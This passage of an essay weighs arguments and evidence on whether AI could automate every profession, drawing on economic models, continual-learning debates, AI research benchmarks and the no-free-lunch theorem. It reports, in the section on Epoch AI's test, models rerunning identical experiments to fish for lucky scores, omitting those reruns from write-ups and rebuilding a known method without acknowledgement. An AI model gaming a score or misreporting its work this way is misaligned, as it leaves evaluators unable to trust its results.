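Restrepo's first premise contains most of the claim about professions. If some amount of computing can do any kind of work, then a machine can do every profession's work, including the parts that aren't computational. He also assumes a perfectly competitive economy, so firms use machines whenever machines are cheaper. The model shows what would follow from such a technology, but it provides no evidence that anyone can build it.

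Restrepo argues that AI could do even work that seems to need a person. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, and is available at any hour, and he asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He thinks enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, though it may cost too much to be practical. Thompson and colleagues offer athletes as a counterexample, because people watch sport partly to see human beings struggle to win, and no amount of computing can supply that. They add that growth doesn't require machines to do everything, only enough kinds of work for output to keep rising. That makes Restrepo's result about growth easier to reach, but the result then no longer gives a reason to expect machines in every profession.

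They also question the second premise. Microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year from 1994 to 2003, but by only 4 percent a year from 2015 to 2018. The parallel chips that run AI kept improving for longer, and from 2014 to 2023 better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. Even so, a machine that can do a task may cost more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for computer vision tasks machines could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

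Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect people to stay necessary for another reason. They think machines will take over any task with measurable results, and that continual learning will speed this up. But someone has to check the output and accept responsibility for it, and human attention doesn't get cheaper the way computing does. Restrepo could answer that checking is also work, so his first premise covers it. Catalini and colleagues reply, in effect, that an AI checking another AI is likely to miss the same errors. They also warn that firms that automate junior jobs stop training the people who would later do the checking.

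### Korinek's scenarios

Restrepo describes an endpoint, while Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has worked on the years before it. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking. The effect on wages depends on whether there is a limit to how much computing tasks require, and on how fast machines move up the ranking.

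| Scenario | Assumption | Simulated wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The ranking has no top, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise forever, roughly in line with 2 percent annual growth |
| Baseline AGI | Machines reach the top in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines reach the top in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
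| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh argue that the ranking has a top because the human brain has finite computing power. The same fact also supports the second premise of the argument from generality.

Wages can collapse before every task is automated, because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. In the model, labour stops being scarce when the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks exceeds the ratio of capital to labour. The simulations start with 61 percent of tasks automated and 4.6 units of capital per unit of labour. If capital stayed at that level, labour would stop being scarce once machines could do 4.6 ÷ 5.6, or 82 percent, of tasks. If capital doubled first, the threshold would be 90 percent. So workers do better when investment keeps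 pace with automation. Scarce natural resources can undo this benefit. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of minerals to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about 10 years, and labour stopped being scarce after 25.

This seems to conflict with Restrepo, who concludes that total wages end up no lower than before, but much of the difference comes from the starting point. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages are the same when everything is automated as when nothing is. They are higher in between, when machines make people more productive but people are still needed. Restrepo compares the two ends, whereas Korinek and Suh describe the fall in wages from the middle, where workers are now.

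*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) looks only as far as 2030. It comes from an institute run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its extreme scenario assumes that by then AI can do or help with half of all work, and that people use it for 60 percent of that half, or 30 percent of all work. The model limits AI to cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62 percent of workers, so AI is involved in almost half of the work in those jobs. In this scenario, AI does 90 percent of its share without a person, and no new human tasks appear.

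In that scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Compared with a world without AI, wages are 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs and 34 percent higher in other jobs. In the modest scenario, AI adds only 1.6 percent to GDP. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to these scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers implied an outcome in between, with GDP 8 percent higher and 4 percent fewer people in cognitive jobs.

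### How far each argument reaches

The argument from generality supports the view that machines could do most computational tasks, but by itself it doesn't cover physical work, such as the manual part of a midwife's job. Schmidhuber wants to go further. When he became an adviser to a Tokyo company in September 2026, he said in Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) that the future of intelligence was "physical AI powered by World Models", meaning AI that can predict how its surroundings will respond. Whether employers would still hire people is a separate question, and he said in 2017 that new jobs would appear.

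Patel's argument supports replacement, at least in offices. He describes AGI as something like the ability to completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks physical jobs would largely follow, because people can quickly learn to do useful work by operating today's robots remotely. That suggests the robots' bodies are good enough but need a better learner to control them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2025) that physical jobs such as plumbing would take longer, but robots will collect more data as firms deploy more of them, "so eventually, it's going to happen". Copying a skill costs almost nothing, but someone still has to build and maintain each plumbing robot.

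Restrepo assumes that machines can do physical work too, since he counts the energy they use as part of computing. Yet he doesn't conclude that every profession will change. Machines would do most bottleneck work, with some people still working beside them. But computing might go to problems such as fusion energy and asteroid defence, "leaving large parts of the labor market unchanged". So hotel staff and musicians might work much as they do now, even if a machine could do any job.

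In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, nearly all work is automated, but people go on working at low wages. Korinek and Suh expect machines to take over some physical tasks late, because walking over rough ground takes far more computing than adding up a column of figures. The 2026 scenarios leave out advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. In their extreme case, almost half of cognitive work is automated and most of the workers are still employed.

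In *Transformative AI*, a June 2026 keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek said that AGI and robots would ultimately be able to do any cognitive or physical task, "if we let them". He classed laws and customers' trust in people as temporary barriers. He thought roles for people might last in human relationships, sport and art, religion, and the oversight of AI. Korinek and Suh had already considered that societies might reserve jobs such as priest and judge for people. In their model, enough reserved jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything.

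## Whether skills trained in advance would be enough

The arguments so far assume a machine that learns on the job or can already do everything. Some people expect equally large effects on office work without either ability. They think developers could train one skill after another into the model before release, as they do now, until the skills cover most of the work.

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, took this view in a 2025 interview with Patel. Bricken said he expected AI to take over white-collar tasks within five years even if AI progress "totally stalls", because the tasks are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect. If he is right, AI could mostly automate many professions even if nobody builds an AI that keeps learning new skills.

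The plan depends on training environments, which are practice versions of a task with a way to score the result. To teach a model to close a company's monthly accounts, a developer could copy an accounting program, fill it with invented invoices, and write a program to check the finished books. The model would then practise the task thousands of times through reinforcement learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that a whole supply chain of companies was building such environments, for skills such as navigating a browser or making financial models in Excel.

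### Why a list of skills may not add up to a job

Patel disputed Bricken's forecast in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He estimated that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave no calculation, and based the estimate mainly on more than 100 hours spent trying to build AI tools for his podcast. Their disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Bricken was talking about tasks, and Patel agreed that AI would automate many of those but was estimating the loss of jobs.

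He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. He compares instructing a model to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. A student plays until her first mistake, then the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and has to play Charlie Parker without having practised. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

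Models do improve within a session. When Patel wrote essays with one, its suggestions were bad for about four paragraphs and became useful once it had seen his rewrites, but the next session started from nothing. The coding agent Claude Code could keep going by summarising its session, but it often undid hard-won improvements because the summary left out the reasons for them.

In December, Patel added an example from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and a model could easily learn it. Patel accepted this but argued that nobody would build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task.

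Suppose, to use invented figures, that an environment costs $50,000 to build and the task takes one worker 20 hours a year at $50 an hour. For a single laboratory, the environment saves $1,000 a year and takes 50 years to pay for itself. If 10,000 firms have the same task, it saves $10 million a year and pays for itself in two days. Training in advance therefore suits work that many firms do in the same way, and the dispute is largely about how much of a job consists of such work. The cost of building environments matters too, because if an AI could build one for $500, even the single laboratory would recover the money in six months. In June, Patel had considered a version of this in which a model would design its own practice problems from a user's comments, but thought it sounded "really hard".

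A more general objection comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. They argue, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must constantly update what it has learned. On this view, better training environments would only postpone the problem.

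### What employers already spend on training

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), a reply to the June essay, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Patel had put far less work into his AI tools than employers put into people. Many employees take years to become worth their salaries. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency that loses money. Mowshowitz accepted an estimate from the AI model Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, with a little less than half of the learning on the job. The estimate is only a guess, but if it is roughly right, people also do most of their learning for work away from the job.

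He argued that a company that spent similar sums on one specialised model could get much further than Patel had. The model could pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor, as junior staff do, so it wouldn't have to handle everything.

Mowshowitz also had practical answers to Patel's complaints. If four paragraphs are enough to show a model someone's style, the user can begin every session with a set of good examples. If a coding agent forgets why an improvement matters, it can write the reason into the code and read it there later, though Mowshowitz didn't know yet whether this worked. These remedies suit lessons that people can put into words, but an editor may not be able to write down a feel for what an audience enjoys.

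Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Patel that AI would not automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress. But in his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he denied that on-the-job learning requires a different kind of method. He argued that people notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning does much the same. He said models learn less than people from each example and are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for judging it favourably. But he saw both weaknesses as matters of degree and thought models were improving on both.

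He also thought that learning was usually not what held the models back. On software projects in mid-2025, they couldn't match a person given three hours, mostly because they got confused or worked badly as agents. For Patel's podcast tasks, he expected ordinary further training with a little reinforcement learning to be enough, and he thought an AI could run the process. No company yet offered this as an easy-to-use feature.

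### What the laboratories' spending shows

In his December essay, Patel treats the laboratories' spending on separate skills as evidence of what they expect. He argues that training models in advance to use Excel is pointless if they will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, AI that can do nearly all office work is not close. People don't train in advance on every program they might one day need. Because the laboratories keep paying for this training, Patel concludes that they don't expect a human-like learner soon.

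This leaves out how quickly a laboratory recovers its costs. If an environment costs $1 million and brings in $250,000 a month, it pays for itself in four months, so a laboratory that expects a human-like learner in two years should still build it. The spending shows only that the laboratory doesn't expect such a learner before the environment has paid for itself.

Training a skill into a model once may also be cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says people underrate how many skills are specific to a single company. That is a reason to doubt that skills trained in advance will be enough, but it isn't evidence of what the laboratories believe, since a laboratory whose AI could learn like a human would still want to teach it the common tools in advance.

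His better evidence is that laboratories teach their models skills unrelated to AI research, such as making a consultant's slides. A laboratory that thought automated researchers would soon solve learning would not need to do this. But it might do so anyway to fund its research, since consultants are already paying customers.

The spending is better evidence about the models themselves. If they picked up unfamiliar software as fast as a new employee does, nobody would pay for thousands of practice runs. Developers also spend billions of dollars on questions and worked answers from doctors and other experts. Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes, thought this implied that models "still lack the critical core of learning". He compared the effort to building expert systems, an earlier kind of AI for which experts had to spell out their reasoning as rules.

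### Could AI invent the missing method?

Even if skills trained in advance can't cover a whole job, they might cover AI research, and automated researchers could then invent a better way for AI to learn. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, made this argument in his comment on the June essay. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would do so by the end of 2028, because he expected superhuman programmers to speed up research so much that ideas otherwise due in 2032 would arrive years earlier.

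In December, Patel called it "super implausible" that models without a child's ability to learn would find an algorithm for it, which people had sought for most of a century. But inventors don't need to have the ability that their invention provides, since people who couldn't fly built aeroplanes. It matters more whether models can do research, which itself involves learning from failed experiments. Two tests published in October 2026 give evidence on this.

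The research institute Epoch AI tested whether models could match a recent invention they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, the chips that train AI, with no internet access. Each model had to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO resembles, on a small scale, the learning method that Patel says is missing.

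GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its technique slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye corrected for the slowdown and excluded gains from chance, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that gain seemed to come from copying known methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 barely did.

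The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and stopped after several failed experiments. So the models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

The test involved one invention and very few runs. The standard was also high, because SDPO is a published success and many human teams that try to invent a training technique produce nothing worth publishing. The result shows that these models couldn't match a good paper on demand, but not how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

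Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, did compare models with people, on a narrower skill. Their eight tasks came from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or person under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The main measure was

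compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs ÷ chip hours the model needs to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's time, though the uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

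The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true, because scores rise slowly towards the end of a run. Suppose an expert scores 95 points after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that scores about 5 percent higher throughout reaches 100 in 20 hours, so a small gain in quality gives it a multiplier of 2.

TasteVal gives the researcher a reliable score after every experiment, which real research often doesn't. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They also found no component new to the literature in 540 of the models' chosen solutions, but they found none in the experts' solutions either, so this isn't evidence that people were more inventive. The experts were better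 at telling real gains from luck. The best of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Owen and Bye saw a worse form of the same weakness.

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the laboratories may not yet be training directly for this skill, and that it may be improving as a by-product of general progress. If so, this counts against Patel's view that developers must add skills one at a time, because the models got better at a kind of judgment that he would expect to require experience.

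TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose what to study, which they seem to be worse at. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher and 50 percent for random guessing. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. However, models wouldn't need to pick the question when looking for the missing learning method, because people have already picked it.

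### The forecasts and the end of 2026

Nobody had solved continual learning by September 2026, when Patel discussed it with Millidge, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to Zhang Yaqi's Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from self-improving AI?"), O'Neill said the developers of Composer, a coding model, test a new version every five hours and release it if it has improved. But when developers make hundreds of small updates for a single company, the usual methods cause forgetting. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but adds little new knowledge. The three guests expected releases to become weekly, then daily, then hourly, and would count the problem as solved only then. A forecast that put the solution in 2026 was therefore too early.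 However, Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models improved substantially over ten plays of a board game.

Douglas and Bricken also forecast that by the end of 2026, a user could tell an AI to do their taxes, and it would search emails and orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return. Patel gave even odds that AI would do similar work for his small business by 2028, and Mowshowitz was inclined to bet on it happening sooner. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Those tasks differ from preparing a tax return, but the result makes Douglas and Bricken's forecast less likely to come true on time.

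Patel himself has changed his mind about automated research. In December 2025 he expected that AI would not have automated all knowledge work by 2030. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. By then AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours. He argues that AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because a laboratory mainly needs to know whether a new recipe works, which it can measure. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

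He has not changed his mind about trained-in skills. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". He now expects narrow skill at AI research to produce a more general learner within about a year. He proposes measuring progress partly by how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. If that is a good measure of learning, then searching for a better learner becomes a task with a score, and TasteVal's models did well on tasks of that kind. Cindy Wu, a critic he answers, says that most of the work is defining a measure that models can't cheat. The reruns in Epoch's test are an example of what she is worried about.

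In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models very different in nature. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, told Kokotajlo there was about a 20 percent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of expert-surpassing AI before 2029 above 50 percent and expects it in 2027.

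## The objection that no learner is general

Kokotajlo, Patel and Erdil disagree about when AI will match human experts at everything. Other researchers think this is the wrong aim. They argue that no learner is general, not even a human, and that specialised systems will do better than one system built for every task. They base part of their case on mathematics from the 1990s.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

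Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search methods. Such a method tries one possible answer after another, sees how good each one is, and uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Wolpert and Macready proved that any two methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. For methods A and B,

Σ P(results | f, m, A) = Σ P(results | f, m, B)

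Here f is a problem, m is the number of different answers tried, and P is the probability of getting a particular series of results. The sum covers every possible problem. If A beats B on some problems, B must beat A by the same total amount on the rest, even if B picks its answers at random.

David Wolpert had already proved a similar theorem for prediction, and a small case shows how it works. Suppose a function f gives each of two inputs, a and b, the value 0 or 1, so there are four possible functions. A learner is given f(a) and must predict f(b), using one of four possible rules.

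| f(a) | f(b) | Predict the same value | Predict the opposite value | Always predict 0 | Always predict 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Every rule is right for exactly two of the four functions. If the learner observes that f(a) is 0, two functions remain possible. One gives f(b) = 0 and the other gives f(b) = 1, so the observation provides no information about f(b). The search theorem holds here too. A method that searches for a 1 and can check only one input succeeds for two of the four functions, whether it checks a or b.

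A longer series of examples doesn't help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on earlier days. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last.

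### Real tasks are not a random draw

The theorem gives every possible function the same weight, and almost all functions are noise. A random string of digits hardly ever has a description much shorter than itself. The chance that some program at least 20 bits shorter than the string could produce it is at most one in 524,288. Real records, by contrast, contain patterns that make them easy to compress.

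Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that data from very different fields share this simplicity, and that neural networks have a matching preference for simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still found the patterns, though the tables had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences over complex ones, and so did similar untrained models.

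Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and say that giving every function equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that, in the search theorem, all methods tie exactly when every problem in the set is equally likely and the set contains every reshuffled version of each problem. In accounting, books with the amounts scattered at random among the invoices would have to be as likely as the real books. Igel and Toussaint report that practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition.

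If only the first and last functions in the table ever occur, the rule that predicts the same value is always right, because the two functions it fails on never come up. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a system that is good at accounting must be worse at radiology. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates the theorem with a general-purpose learner that does moderately well on every kind of problem, but a learner can also do very well on all the problems people have and badly on the noise.

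Wolpert doesn't believe that all problems are equally likely either. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he calls the even weighting a tool for proving other results. He adds that knowing some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell anyone which learning method to use, because the method's built-in preferences also have to fit the problems. This applies even to the most cautious procedure, which is to try several methods, test each on examples held back from training, and keep the best. Goldblum and colleagues show that a single learner can work this way across many kinds of data. Wolpert points out that, averaged over all possible problems, keeping the worst method would do just as well. He accepts that no scientist would do this, since everyone assumes methods that do well in tests will also do well on real problems.

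As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, the theorem still rules out a universal learner that works from data alone. Every learner needs some preference among the patterns that fit its data. Schmidhuber's OOPS, for instance, usually favoured short programs. The claim about professions needs only a learner whose preferences suit human work. People are such learners, since the same school-leaver could train as an accountant or a radiologist.

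### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, dispute that people are general learners. They argue that evolution made people good at a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people can't see how narrow the range is. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, but who plays far worse than a program that can run on an ordinary computer. They think Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it.

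They then argue that one system for everything wastes its capacity. If a learner spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem for the same conclusion. Both arguments work against a system that is supposed to do anything computable, but they have little force against a system for all professions, because the number of professions is finite and their tasks are far from a random sample of all possible tasks.

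Their practical argument is stronger. Tasks trained in one network share its limited capacity, and training on one can change the weights in ways that worsen performance on another. Suppose a tax system and an audit system each need 10 billion weights, and 6 billion in each would store the same knowledge of language and arithmetic. A single network for both needs 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 billion. If each network is limited to 10 billion weights, two specialists will each do their own task better than one generalist would. If the limit is 14 billion, the generalist can do both jobs with 6 billion fewer weights than the two specialists. The case for specialists therefore depends on how much the tasks share and how tight the limit is. In earlier results, sharing hurt the Atari model but helped the merged software agents.

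Goldfeder and colleagues' best example is AlphaFold, which was built to predict the shapes of proteins and set a new standard of accuracy. They expect that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would be worse at proteins than a protein specialist. LeCun and Manyika (2026) note that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, though there is hope of more generic ones. But Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for a system that contains specialists. Many large language models already process each piece of text with only some of their weights, chosen to suit that piece. If a network like this counts as a set of specialists, Schmidhuber's One Big Net could count as one too, and the objection would be much weaker against his proposal.

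They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of general intelligence, meaning an AI "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns something new, because a list of tasks it can already do would never be complete. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

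### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had made the same case in public in December 2025, while he was leaving Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he told a podcast human generality is "simply an illusion". He said we "suck" at chess because we don't have the memory or speed to explore many lines of play.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. He called a system general if its design could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has this ability, and Hassabis regards both human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also thought LeCun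 had overlooked the more important part of the chess example, which is that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game, as well as science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is a fair reply to the argument about Turing machines. A home computer from 1995 is also roughly a Turing machine, but an employer couldn't judge from that how fast it could learn bookkeeping. Hutter's method had the same weakness.

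Hassabis's point about invention is harder to dismiss. Evolution didn't prepare anyone to read X-rays or consolidate the accounts of twenty subsidiaries, yet people do both for a living. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that people do this work badly, as they do chess, but that would give machines more room to overtake them and make it more likely that AI would reach those professions.

The two men agree on more than their language suggests. Both accept that a finite learner must specialise, and neither denies that people can learn a great variety of jobs. In 2026 The Decoder reported that LeCun, who had by then moved to AMI Labs, sees solving new problems without prior training as evidence of intelligence, but not a store of learned skills. Professional work requires both. A tax adviser relies on learned skills on most days, but has to solve a new problem when a client brings an unfamiliar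 case.

### One system or many?

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the idea that a single model or design should do every task, but they do not deny that AI could reach every profession. Their goal is a machine that can learn to beat people at any human task, including physical ones, which is more than the claim about professions requires. They expect developers to build the best specialist for each important area and combine specialists where necessary. They object to the first step of the four-step chain, the single learner, but offer another way to reach the second.

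Goldfeder and colleagues also settle part of the disagreement by definition. In 2005, Nils Nilsson wrote that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people get paid for, which is close to the claim about professions. They object that paid work is only a subset of all tasks, so a definition based on it shouldn't use the word "general". That objection is about the word, and a machine that met Nilsson's definition could still replace an accountant.

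Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described a world of specialised systems in more detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pictured AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a particular kind of task and delivering a limited result. One service might translate contracts and another check tax returns. Some services would develop new ones. If a firm needed help with an unusual kind of lease, a development service could gather the data, then train, test and deliver a system. Drexler expected the collection eventually to cover any task people wanted done, so it would be general even if no single part was.

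This arrangement avoids catastrophic forgetting between services, because training the lease system doesn't change the weights of the tax system. But what the tax system learns from its clients doesn't reach the audit system unless someone arranges it, whereas Patel's hive mind would spread such lessons automatically. Small professions would also depend on how easily the development services could build new services. If each one needed a large team and months of work, nobody would build one for a profession of 300 people, whereas a single learner might pick up the work from one of its members.

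The proposal of Goldfeder and colleagues also has some tension in it, because something has to do the adapting, and a system that could quickly turn itself into a specialist in any human task would already be a general problem solver for practical purposes. They reply that the brain is a system of systems and that adaptation will need many kinds of model working together. But this reply is about the learner's internal structure, and a learner with many parts can still work as a single general learner, just as an employer hires one person whose brain has many parts.

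### A world bigger than the learner

Sutton and Javed argue from a different limit, which is also why they object to training in advance. They want to build a general learner, but they think it could never hold everything it might need. Javed called this the big world hypothesis. According to a summary of his talk by the Alberta research institute Amii (2023), for many problems the world is many times larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best way to act even with unlimited data.

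Other people are one reason. Sutton told an MIT audience in May 2026 that no agent can fully model the other agents around it, because their minds are as complex as its own (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). Applying this to jobs in an interview with Patel, he said a new employee becomes useful by learning what particular colleagues and clients want. Their wants may differ from the average person's, and nobody could teach all of them in advance.

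The hypothesis also implies that a finite learner should sometimes discard what it has learned. Suppose an office files one return a month, under rule A from October to March and rule B from April to September. A learner with room for only one rule that always keeps rule A gets 6 of the 12 returns right. If it switches to the other rule after each mistake, it gets 10 right. A learner with room for both rules and the calendar could get all 12 right without learning anything further. Continual adaptation helps in this example because the smaller learner can't store everything it needs.

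*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) divides the errors of a learner with limited capacity into two parts, one resembling forgetting and the other resembling a loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new things. It proposes that in a good test of continual learning, extra capacity should always help, and the best learner with limited capacity should never stop learning.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, built a mathematical setting with both properties. Their agent is part of the world it acts in, like a pattern of cells in a simulated grid, so the world is always larger than the agent however much the agent grows. They give the agent a score called interactivity:

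interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is again the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, either from scratch or with the past available. If the agent's future behaviour takes 100 bits to describe from scratch and 30 bits given its past, the score is 70. Endless repetition scores low because it is simple, and random behaviour scores low because the past doesn't help to predict it.

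Lewandowski and colleagues proved that an agent pursuing a practical version of this score is limited by its capacity, and that if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second result follows largely from their choice of score, which compares an agent that keeps learning with a frozen copy of itself, so an agent that stops learning scores zero. The proof doesn't show that an accounting system has to keep learning. They also tested small networks that received only their own past actions as input. Ordinary nonlinear deep networks couldn't keep their scores up, while simpler linear ones could, and larger linear networks scored higher. Standard networks may therefore fail at continual learning even when it is the only goal.

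Sutton doesn't draw LeCun's conclusion from this. At MIT, he said he wanted an agent whose design contains "nothing specific to the world", and he could imagine its core being about five pages of code. The agent would use a general method to acquire specific knowledge. The no-free-lunch theorem still applies, because even five pages of code include preferences about which patterns to look for. Sutton is betting that one set of preferences will suit everything in the world that people care about.

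### How much can a trillion weights hold?

If a finite learner can't keep everything, how much a profession needs becomes important. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed's target at Oak Lab is a mind with a trillion parameters, or weights, that runs on 20 watts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates from controlled experiments with simple facts that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. A trillion weights would then hold

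1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 250 billion bytes, or 250 gigabytes

By the same estimate, a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A model with a trillion weights has about 143 times that capacity.

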